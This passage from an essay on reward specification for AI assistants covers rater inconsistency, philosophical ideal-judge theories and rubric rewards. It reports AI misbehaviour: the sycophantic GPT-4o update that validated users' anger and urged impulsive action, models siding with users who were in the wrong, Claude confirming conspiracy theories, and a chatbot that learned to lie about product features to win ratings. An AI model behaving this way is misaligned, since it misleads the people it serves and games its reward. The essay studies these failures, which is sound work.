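| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

Among the explanations specific enough to trace to one response, more fitted the original choice than the swapped one. These people remembered something about the response they chose, even though they did not object to the swap. A better test of whether they had a preference would be to show them both responses later and ask them to choose again. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, a swap influenced which face people chose afterwards. This suggests the preference was easy to change, but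 not that it never existed.

The experiment gives a stronger reason to distrust people's explanations. In 42 cases, people gave specific reasons for a choice they had not made. When people did not object to the swap, their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone held the preference before being asked about it. The 91% does not measure the error rate in ordinary training data, because developers record the original choice without swapping it.

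People notice swaps more often when the subject matters to them. In earlier studies, they detected 13% of swapped faces but between a third and a half of reversed answers to moral questions. Someone deciding whether to write to a former partner would probably notice if the page showed the opposite advice as their choice.

### Whether raters were just careless

Inattentive raters are a simpler explanation for much of this instability. Inattention is probably why one person gave 47 points to a reply that only repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but such checks catch only the most careless people.

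There is also some evidence of hesitation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them. Raters who went back and forth at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters. Someone who keeps comparing the responses is presumably trying to decide, so at least some disagreement seems to come from close choices. But this is disagreement between people, and it doesn't directly show whether the same person would choose differently next time.

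Careful raters can give fairly stable answers to some questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then judged some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every second judgement was within one point of the first. But one point is a quarter of the scale, and a gap of that size would have counted as inconsistent in PRISM. Judging similarity is also different from judging which response is better.

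### Where one person plausibly has a stable preference

A person's preference is most likely to be stable when one response clearly fails to do what they asked. No careful reader wants a reply that only repeats their question, and they would probably reject it whether they compared it with another reply, rated it on a slider or judged it a week later. The same applies to a reply with a factual mistake that would spoil the person's plans. In these cases, an inconsistent score is probably the rater's mistake.

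A stable preference is also plausible for requests that people make often and whose results they soon see. Someone who asks for a summary of their team's emails every Monday will find out by Tuesday whether it left out something important, and may develop a firm preference about length and detail. This resembles the market experiments in which preference reversals disappeared, although an assistant's user usually faces no harsh penalty for being inconsistent. The penalties in those experiments may have taught people to be consistent without revealing what they had originally wanted. But even a preference acquired through practice can serve as a target once it is stable.

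There may be no fact about whether a person prefers "Hi there!" to "Hello!", and the choice matters little. A person may have only a weak tendency to prefer one of two competent poems, or one of two clear explanations of the same thing, and that tendency may change with how they are asked. A small difference in reward between such responses should not count as an improvement unless it persists when the person is asked in more than one way.

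The advice about the letter is harder, because the person may care a great deal and still have no stable preference between the two replies. While they are set on writing, they will probably prefer the brisk reply no matter how someone asks. If they are undecided, the warm reply may appeal when they think about being hurt again, and the brisk one when they think about what they never got to say. Choosing between the replies may then be part of deciding whether to write, in which case they would have no earlier preference for a reward model to predict.

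## Approval at the time, later judgement and expert judgement

Someone may be sure that a reply is good, then act on it and be just as sure a week later that it was bad. Two people may also disagree because one has spent years studying the subject. In both cases the judgements can be careful and sincere, so repeating the question or wording it better will not remove the conflict. OpenAI faced this kind of conflict when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

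### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the sycophancy worse, since users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

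OpenAI had several sources of evidence about the new version. One was an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Source | What it indicated | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings used in training | Which answers users liked at the time | Whether they liked an answer because it agreed with them |
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results | Sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured |
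| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | How sycophantic it was |
| Expert testers | The behaviour "felt" slightly off | The cause, since some testers worried more about tone and style |

The A/B test was a weak check on the training because it also measured thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people, the model should also do well in a test that counts those ratings.

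OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because some testers had vague doubts about it. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. For that decision, users' approval at the time served as the gold reward.

Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend after the release and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

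OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". The model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company decided that it should have paid more attention to the testers. OpenAI reports no score on which the new version did worse than the old one. The clearest standard behind its verdict was a passage in the Model Spec, its published specification of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy but which people had to apply by judgement.

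Later approval may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to reverse the change, because the weekend's evidence included user feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports that some respected people in AI think the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the public backlash. Lambert disagrees and attributes the episode to an error in training and evaluation.

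The verdict did not require a complete gold reward. Urging an angry person to act on impulse is a serious fault by almost any reasonable standard, and OpenAI could return to a version that did so less. It is harder to say whether the update was worse overall. Lambert wonders whether it was a far better assistant for most interactions and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An overall judgement would depend on how far better help with everyday tasks makes up for worse advice to someone in distress, and none of OpenAI's measures covers that trade-off.

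### Flattery and its effects

OpenAI published no figures on how much users liked the update or how it affected them, but researchers have since measured both for flattery in general. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time on average. The news site The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

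In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to approve or disapprove of what they had done. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. On seven-point scales, approval raised their confidence that they were in the right by 1.0 to 2.0 points and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by 0.5 to 1.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

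This is good evidence that people can prefer worse advice, at least in the imagined disputes, where the forum's verdict provides a standard. The experiment with real conflicts had no such standard. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the disapproving model had to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. Some of the people who became more willing to apologise may therefore have done nothing wrong. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effects of approval from those of condemnation.

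In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship. The flattering assistant's users found it more helpful throughout the three weeks. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral assistant's users (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

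In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a single conversation with the flattering assistant to one with the neutral assistant. The flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the disapproving replies.

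### Approval and regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar conflicts in ordinary use. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential.

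The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had actually made a judgement or taken an action at odds with their own values.

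Some of these cases closely resemble the request about the letter to a former partner. Claude had drafted messages or coached users on what to write to former partners, relatives and romantic interests. After sending the messages, users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of these users would probably have given the draft a thumbs-up before they sent it.

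However, this is not a clean comparison of early and late ratings, because the signs of regret came from the same conversation that the user rated. Someone who has just complained about the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases. The data also miss anyone who regretted following the advice but never told Claude.

Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, also received more thumbs-up than average. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

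Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would also favour such replies, as users appeared to. They used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen hardly changed as the number of responses grew, so the reward model neither strongly favoured these replies nor screened them out.

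### Rating the same conversation again

A better test is to have the same person rate the same conversation twice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation afterwards and again when they open a related email, such as a hotel booking after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases, falling in 32. Their rating of its relevance changed in 54 cases, falling in 36 and rising in 18.

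Interviews suggest that some people revised their ratings because they had learned something. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then found that the policy was no longer in force. Another discussed a school project, then consulted several papers and raised the rating.

The statistical evidence is weak. The fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045). All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. A test that treated the 29 changes as independent would give a far smaller value, so this one probably treated each participant as a single case. Ratings near the top of a five-point scale also have little room to rise.

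People also change their answers when nothing relevant has happened. In the three-day test described earlier, they repeated only 68% of their choices. To find out how much the consequences affect later ratings, researchers would need a comparison group that rated conversations again without any related event.

Asking users about regret does not always reveal a difference between chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalised chatbots with an ordinary one over several sessions and found no significant difference between the groups in users' regret about the information they had shared or the decisions they had made.

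In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between early and late ratings in a simulated shop. Customers asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given before customers learned whether the product met their needs, and another on ratings given afterwards. Language models played the customers during training, and people then tried both chatbots.

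| People's verdict | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots look equally good on immediate ratings. But a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. Liang and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. Lying does not improve a rating given after the customer knows the outcome, because what the chatbot says does not change the television's resolution.

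In the shop example, however, ratings can be checked against something close to a correct answer. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked what the customer required. Otherwise they divided the lowest price of a suitable product by the price the customer paid, so paying $500 when a suitable one cost $400 would score 0.8. They could therefore check that later ratings tracked this score better than immediate ones did, but no comparable score exists for the letter.

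### Expert and lay readers

Short fiction rarely has later consequences to judge it by, but a skilled reader may notice things that others miss. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the preferences of 28 readers from leading American creative writing programmes with those of 516 other college-educated readers. Both groups chose between two excerpts of up to 450 words that imitated the same well-known author, one by a trained writer and the other by an AI model. The readers did not know which was which.

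At first the models were given only instructions and examples. The reported odds ratios imply that, at this stage, the experts preferred the AI excerpt for quality roughly a quarter of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. A reward model trained on either group's choices would therefore tend to give higher scores to the kind of writing the other group liked less.

The researchers then trained a model further on each author's complete works. The experts and general readers had disagreed about which writing was better in the first comparison, but now both groups preferred the AI excerpts for quality, the experts 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

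Experts also agreed with one another more about the quality of the first set of excerpts, with a kappa of 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers. An expert's choice is therefore a better guide to what other experts will think, but this does not show that the experts are right. They tended to reject excerpts that software could easily identify as AI writing, partly because these contained more clichés. Someone who reads a lot of fiction may be tired of a phrase that a casual reader still enjoys.

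The experts may also share tastes they learned in their training programmes. They had written the human excerpts, although none judged their own.

The case for relying on expert judgement is stronger when a reply may contain faults that lay readers cannot detect. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example by tracking their phones. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between responses that experts considered perfect and responses in which experts found faults. The lay participants did not rate whether the advice was correct, so they did not directly disagree with the experts, but a developer who relied on their ratings would have missed the faults.

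### Whose judgement should have priority

The best argument for later judgement rests on the user's own standards. A customer who wanted an 8K television and learns that the one they bought isn't 8K will withdraw their approval of the chatbot without anyone telling them what to want. An expert who knows the specifications can reach the same verdict sooner. In such cases the later or expert judgement deserves priority because it applies the same standard with better information.

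Later judgement also reflects luck. Suppose that people who follow the brisk reply and write to a former partner rate the reply 90 out of 100 when writing goes well, which happens 40% of the time, and 20 when it goes badly. The average is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48. If people who follow the warm reply and wait always rate it 55, waiting is the better advice by this measure. Yet 40% of the people who wrote will call the brisk reply excellent. Averaging over many people removes the luck, but the result may not apply to someone whose situation differs from theirs.

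An average helps less when the choice changes the person who judges it. Someone who writes to their former partner and gets back together with them may be glad a year later, but they might have been equally glad if they had waited and met someone else. Each reply would get a high rating from the person who followed it, and the ratings would not show which reply was better.

An assistant can also influence the user's later judgement. Liang and colleagues' defence of hindsight works because a chatbot can't alter a television, but it can alter what a user believes and perhaps what they value, as with the users who continued to believe conspiracy theories. If an assistant has persuaded someone that they were right to end a friendship, that belief may be why they still approve of its advice a year later.

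Deferring to experts requires choosing which experts to ask. A therapist and a novelist might both have something useful to say about the letter, and they might disagree. Experts can also detect a problem without identifying it. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the update, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

Users may also be the proper authority on what they wanted. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. These participants were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. If someone wants to feel understood in the moment and the reply achieves that, it's hard to call their approval a mistake.

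Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, even if its intentions are good. A developer who overrules users' approval for the users' own good takes a similar risk.

But users' authority on what they want does not cover everything in a reply. A false statement is still false if the user likes it, and a user's wish to hear that they were right in a quarrel does not determine what they owe the other person.

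Letting users judge replies to their own requests may also cause sycophancy. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, as suspecting this. A separate rater is less likely to be swayed by flattery aimed at the user, but has to guess what the user wanted, as the InstructGPT raters did.

The reader's enjoyment that evening seems a reasonable standard for a bedtime story, while it makes sense to judge a television after the customer has used it. The letter is harder to judge. The person knows tonight what they want to say, but they won't know until later how their former partner responded. A therapist may know how such letters usually turn out, but not what this relationship meant to the person. Some philosophers therefore appeal to an imagined judge who knows all of this.

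## The preferences of an ideal judge

One proposal is that the better reply about the letter is the one preferred by an ideal judge, who would know even how this former partner would react. If that is right, open-ended requests have a true reward, even though no actual rater can report it.

### The critic and the adviser

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argues that nobody consistently applies the view that taste cannot be mistaken. On that view, a feeling of pleasure can't fail to match the world as a belief can, because it doesn't describe anything, so a thousand readers can have a thousand different feelings about a poem and all be right. Hume replies that someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain.

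Hume therefore looks for a standard in the people best equipped to judge. They have the good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose, a delicate taste that picks up small qualities, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice. Few people meet all five conditions, and the joint verdict of those who do is Hume's "true standard of taste and beauty".

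Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other calls it good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove. A reader can likewise be a better judge of poems than others without being able to show it.

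The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a more personal standard in 1986. It pairs an actual person, A, with A+, an idealized version of A who has full information about A's psychology, history and circumstances and makes no mistakes about how to achieve a goal. What is good for A is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want", as quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007).

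*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, explains why what A+ wants for himself is the wrong standard. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and has no wish to look. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant why the sky is blue has a fully informed self who needs no explanation, but who can still advise on which of two explanations the actual person should want.

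Applied to an assistant's responses, the argument for an ideal judge runs as follows.

1. People's preferences between responses can be mistaken, because people lack information, skill or impartiality.
2. A judge who lacks none of these is possible, at least in principle.
3. All such judges would rank the responses in the same way.
4. Their ranking has authority over which response is better for the person who asked.
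5. So the responses have a true ranking, and a reward that departs from it is wrong.

### Why correct a preference at all

Few people would deny that preferences can be mistaken. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. People can also fail to want something they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted.

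The philosopher David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that preferences make things good should want to correct them. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to repair it. Enoch argues that this natural reason for correction applies only when there is an independent truth to detect. People who idealise preferences usually think that the ideal preference itself makes something good, so they need a different reason.

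Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would vary the order of the flavours and have the person cleanse their palate between them. These precautions give the person an accurate impression of each flavour, and the tester can take them without knowing beforehand which flavour ought to win. If a preference is based on a false impression of a flavour, it is, in a sense, a preference for something else.

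This reply works well for ice cream and for many assistant responses. A user who likes a response because they mistakenly think its references are real would prefer a response with real references, which is not the one they were given. The reply works less well when information changes what the person cares about instead of correcting their beliefs about the options.

### Whether one judge can know enough

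Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, earlier called the whole approach unworkable. Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another in the same way. In Sobel's example, a judge who has tried many possible kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody.

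Perhaps the judge could live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has since changed. The process might also drive the judge mad. Even a sane judge, used to perfection, might conclude that the ordinary person's life is so limited that they would be better off dead.

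Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, makes a related argument about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains it by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating one flavour doesn't change a person's tastes much, but each of these lives requires a different sort of person to appreciate it. A judge who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

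Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Another reply is that a judge can know enough about a life without living it. The LessWrong discussion *Against utilitarianism* attributes this view to a 2006 dissertation by Anton Tupa, who doubts that evaluating something depends much on knowing what it feels like.

For most requests to an assistant, the judge also has a much smaller task than the one Sobel and Rosati had in mind. The judge can compare two explanations of why the sky is blue without living two lives. The reply about the letter is closer to the cases that worried them, because one choice may lead back into the relationship and the other away from it. After a few years, what the person cares about could depend on which choice they made.

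### Whether ideal judges would agree

Suppose that ideal judges are possible. The argument also needs them to agree, and here the objections are stronger.

Richard Brandt, another defender of idealised preferences, counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly confronting the desire with the relevant facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. The professor is supposed to ask which job he would prefer after this treatment.

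But there are many ways to take in the same facts. The professor might read statistics about the city, watch films of it or spend a winter there, and he might begin with the traffic or with the beaches. The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other showed that the way a question presents its facts can change the answer. With unlimited information, the professor would eventually meet every fact in every form, but he would still meet them in some order. If that order has a lasting effect on what he wants, "what he would prefer with full information" does not pick out one preference.

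A person's outlook also changes with age. Sobel pointed out that this gives each person many ideal selves, one for each moment, and that they may give conflicting advice. crazy88 and the essay's co-author consider replying that the ideal selves could form a parliament that votes and trades. They think this could work as a rough guide to a person's values, though perhaps not as a definition of them. As a definition, it would have the problems of any vote. Three ideal selves can produce a cycle as easily as three raters can, and someone has to choose the voting rule.

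Hume concedes that good judges will sometimes disagree. He thinks most differences of taste come from some defect in the judge, but that others come from individual temperament and the customs of a person's age and country. A reader might prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. One person likes concise writing and another likes ornament. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable", and says that no standard can decide between them. The experts who disliked AI prose that lay readers enjoyed may therefore have had better taste than those readers, or just different taste.

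A defender of the ideal judge can accept some disagreement among a person's ideal selves. A contributor to *Against utilitarianism* compares a person's good to baldness, whose definition shouldn't be expected to draw a sharp line between two nearly identical heads. If some ideal selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. This seems right, and it keeps the ideal judge useful wherever the ideal selves all agree. But it gives up the claim that every pair of responses has a true ranking, which a reward model's single score implies.

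### Whether the verdict matters to the person

Rosati also questions why the actual person should care what an ideal self wants. In Norlin's example, someone hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To understand that hurt fully, her ideal self must feel what the friends feel, and so would want her to stop. But the actual person may lack that empathy, so what her ideal self wants may not move her. Likewise, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want her to.

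Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. If the tactless friend would like to be kinder, the preferences of her more empathetic self reflect something she already cares about. This helps with people who have such ideals, but the objection still applies to those who don't.

Norlin suggests a judge who knows only everything the person could know, instead of everything there is to know. Such a judge would be easier to recognise as the same person. But the limit is vague, since what people can know depends on how much time, teaching and effort one allows them. A week of research and ten years of study could lead to different verdicts on the same poem.

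These objections weaken the ideal-judge account but don't rule it out. Sobel called the approach unworkable in 1994, but fifteen years later he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

A developer cannot ask an ideal judge for its verdicts, so they would have to infer them from what actual people do. This means separating what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two.

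They describe a person by two things. A reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, with whatever skill or bias the person has. Together they produce the person's policy π, a full list of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The first result is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Someone could therefore claim that a rater secretly hates every response the rater has ever chosen, and the claim would fit all the evidence. More evidence doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy.

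Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour needs a program about as long as the simplest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs need hardly anything more:

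- the person wants nothing and just acts this way;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly;
- the person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. Any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour can be replaced by the reversed reward function and a planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives, then acts on the result. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is about the same length.

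Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are biases and how strong each bias is. This part is a conjecture, since a good theory of the mind might describe behaviour very briefly and also identify the biases. But even if the sensible account were the simplest, its mirror image would be nearly as simple.

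The rival accounts can be reasonable. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. Her call fits either of these opposite goals because each is paired with a reasonable way of judging the cards.

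Raters who prefer longer answers raise the same problem. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time when it has 100 extra words. Let v be how much the rater values the extra words and b how strongly a bias towards length affects the choice. Using the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(longer answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + b)))

This equals 80% when v + b is about 1.39. Many combinations have that sum.

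| Account of the rater | v | b | Chooses the longer answer | Would choose without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values detail | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | Usually the longer |
| Mistakes length for quality | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | Either equally often |
| Values brevity but has a strong bias | −1 | 2.39 | 80% | Usually the shorter |

Another 10,000 ratings of the same kind would help estimate the sum more precisely but would give no information about how to divide it, and the ideal judge's verdict depends entirely on that division.

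Researchers could run a different test in which the 100 extra words only repeat the first paragraph. If the rater still picks the longer answer 80% of the time, most people would call it a bias, because they assume that hardly anyone wants to read the same thing twice. Researchers could also point out the repetition and ask again. If the rater switches to the shorter answer, the natural conclusion is that the first choice was a mistake. That conclusion assumes that a choice made after noticing a relevant fact counts for more than one made before.

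Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that we cannot get from observation alone. They link the need for such assumptions to another of Hume's arguments, that we cannot derive how things ought to be solely from how they are.

People share many of these assumptions, which makes their result less discouraging than it may sound. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. When crowdworkers missed false statements in confident answers, researchers could call this a mistake because they assumed that people checking for errors want to find them. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short restatement of the theorem, suggests that an AI that understood human concepts might get most of what it needs by treating a collection of psychology research as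 roughly true.

The shared assumptions do not settle harder cases, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ideas of rationality also vary between cultures. If a grieving user prefers a long, gentle answer to a short one with the same information, observers may disagree about whether this is a bias towards length or a reasonable wish for company. Someone has to decide whether the preference is a bias before we can say what an ideal judge would prefer.

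### Three requests

Idealisation works best for factual explanations. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and one response is that it reflects the sea, while the other is that air scatters blue light more than red. If the user wants to understand the sky, any judge who knows the facts will prefer the second response, which is also the explanation in a physics textbook.

If both explanations are correct, but one uses an equation and the other compares light to waves passing a post, the better one depends on the reader. An ideal judge can take this into account. Hume says that a critic must judge a speech from the position of the audience it addresses, and Railton's adviser knows exactly how much physics the user understands. A physics student and a parent with a curious six-year-old may need different explanations, but each may have a single best one. If two comparisons are equally clear,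 though, a judge may have no reason to prefer either.

A condolence letter is harder because it concerns at least two people. Suppose a user asks for help writing to a colleague whose father has died. One draft is three plain sentences, and the other is warm and says the father is at peace with God. An ideal judge would know whether the colleague is religious and whether those words would comfort or hurt. It would also reject a draft that invented a fishing trip with the father.

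But the user's ideal self and the colleague's ideal self may want different letters. The warm draft might comfort the colleague most, while the user, a reserved person who barely knew the father, might feel dishonest signing it. Making both people better informed doesn't show how much weight to give each one's preference. Railton's account covers only what is good for one person, so if we apply it to the user, the colleague's comfort counts only as far as it affects the user's own good.

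Rosati's worry also applies to the user. A fully informed version of this reserved person would understand the colleague's grief far more vividly and might want to send a letter the actual user would never write. One can argue that the ideal self knows better, or that a condolence letter should sound like the person who sends it. The request therefore has several defensible answers, even when everyone knows all the facts.

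An ideal judge can still rule out many poems. If a user asks for a poem about leaving home, Hume's critic will reject one that loses its rhythm by accident or relies on worn-out phrases. Having read widely, the critic would also notice if an assistant opened nearly every piece with the same line, as one of the story-writing assistants did.

Suppose that two poems survive this scrutiny, one tender and the other funny. Hume counts this kind of difference among those that no standard can settle. A particular reader's ideal selves may settle it, if they all prefer the same poem. But a reader who spent years on elegies before discovering comic verse might come to prefer the tender poem, and the same reader might prefer the funny one after discovering the two genres in the opposite order. If both orders of reading are free of error and nothing about the actual reader favours either, there is no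 fact about which poem the reader's ideal self would choose.

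## Written standards as the gold reward

Even if nothing determines whether the tender poem or the funny one is better, someone can still decide. Newspapers do this with spelling. Neither "judgement" nor "judgment" is more correct, but once an editor puts one of them in the style guide, a reporter who uses the other has made a mistake. In the same way, a developer can decide what counts as a good response, write it down, and treat the score under that written standard as the gold reward. The standard exists, and critics can object to particular lines in it, which they can't do with the single number a reward model outputs.

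### From criteria to a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, like the marking scheme a teacher uses for essays. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, turn rubrics into rewards. A language model, GPT-5 in their main experiments, reads the user's request and writes criteria for it, each with a weight from 1 to 3. It does this before the assistant answers, so every response to that request faces the same criteria. A second language model, the grader, then takes each criterion in turn and decides whether a response meets it: yes (1 point), partly (0.5) or no (0). The rubric score is the weighted average:

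score = sum of (weight × points) / sum of weights

A rubric for the request about the letter to a former partner might have three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Brisk reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the user decide whether to write now | 3 | Yes | Partly |
| Offers wording the user could send | 2 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges how the user feels | 1 | Yes | No |

The warm reply scores (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67 and the brisk reply scores (1.5 + 2 + 0)/6 = 0.58. If the first two weights were swapped, the warm reply would score 0.50 and the brisk one 0.67. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

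Weng and colleagues combine the rubric score with two others. Short programs check requirements such as word limits, and a language model gives the whole response a mark out of 10. On RewardBench v2, a test of how well a scorer ranks responses, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall mark alone 80.0, while the two together scored 84.7, so each seems to measure something the other doesn't. The rubric alone scored slightly lower, at 75.0, when one of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the criteria instead of GPT-5.

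### How far experts agree

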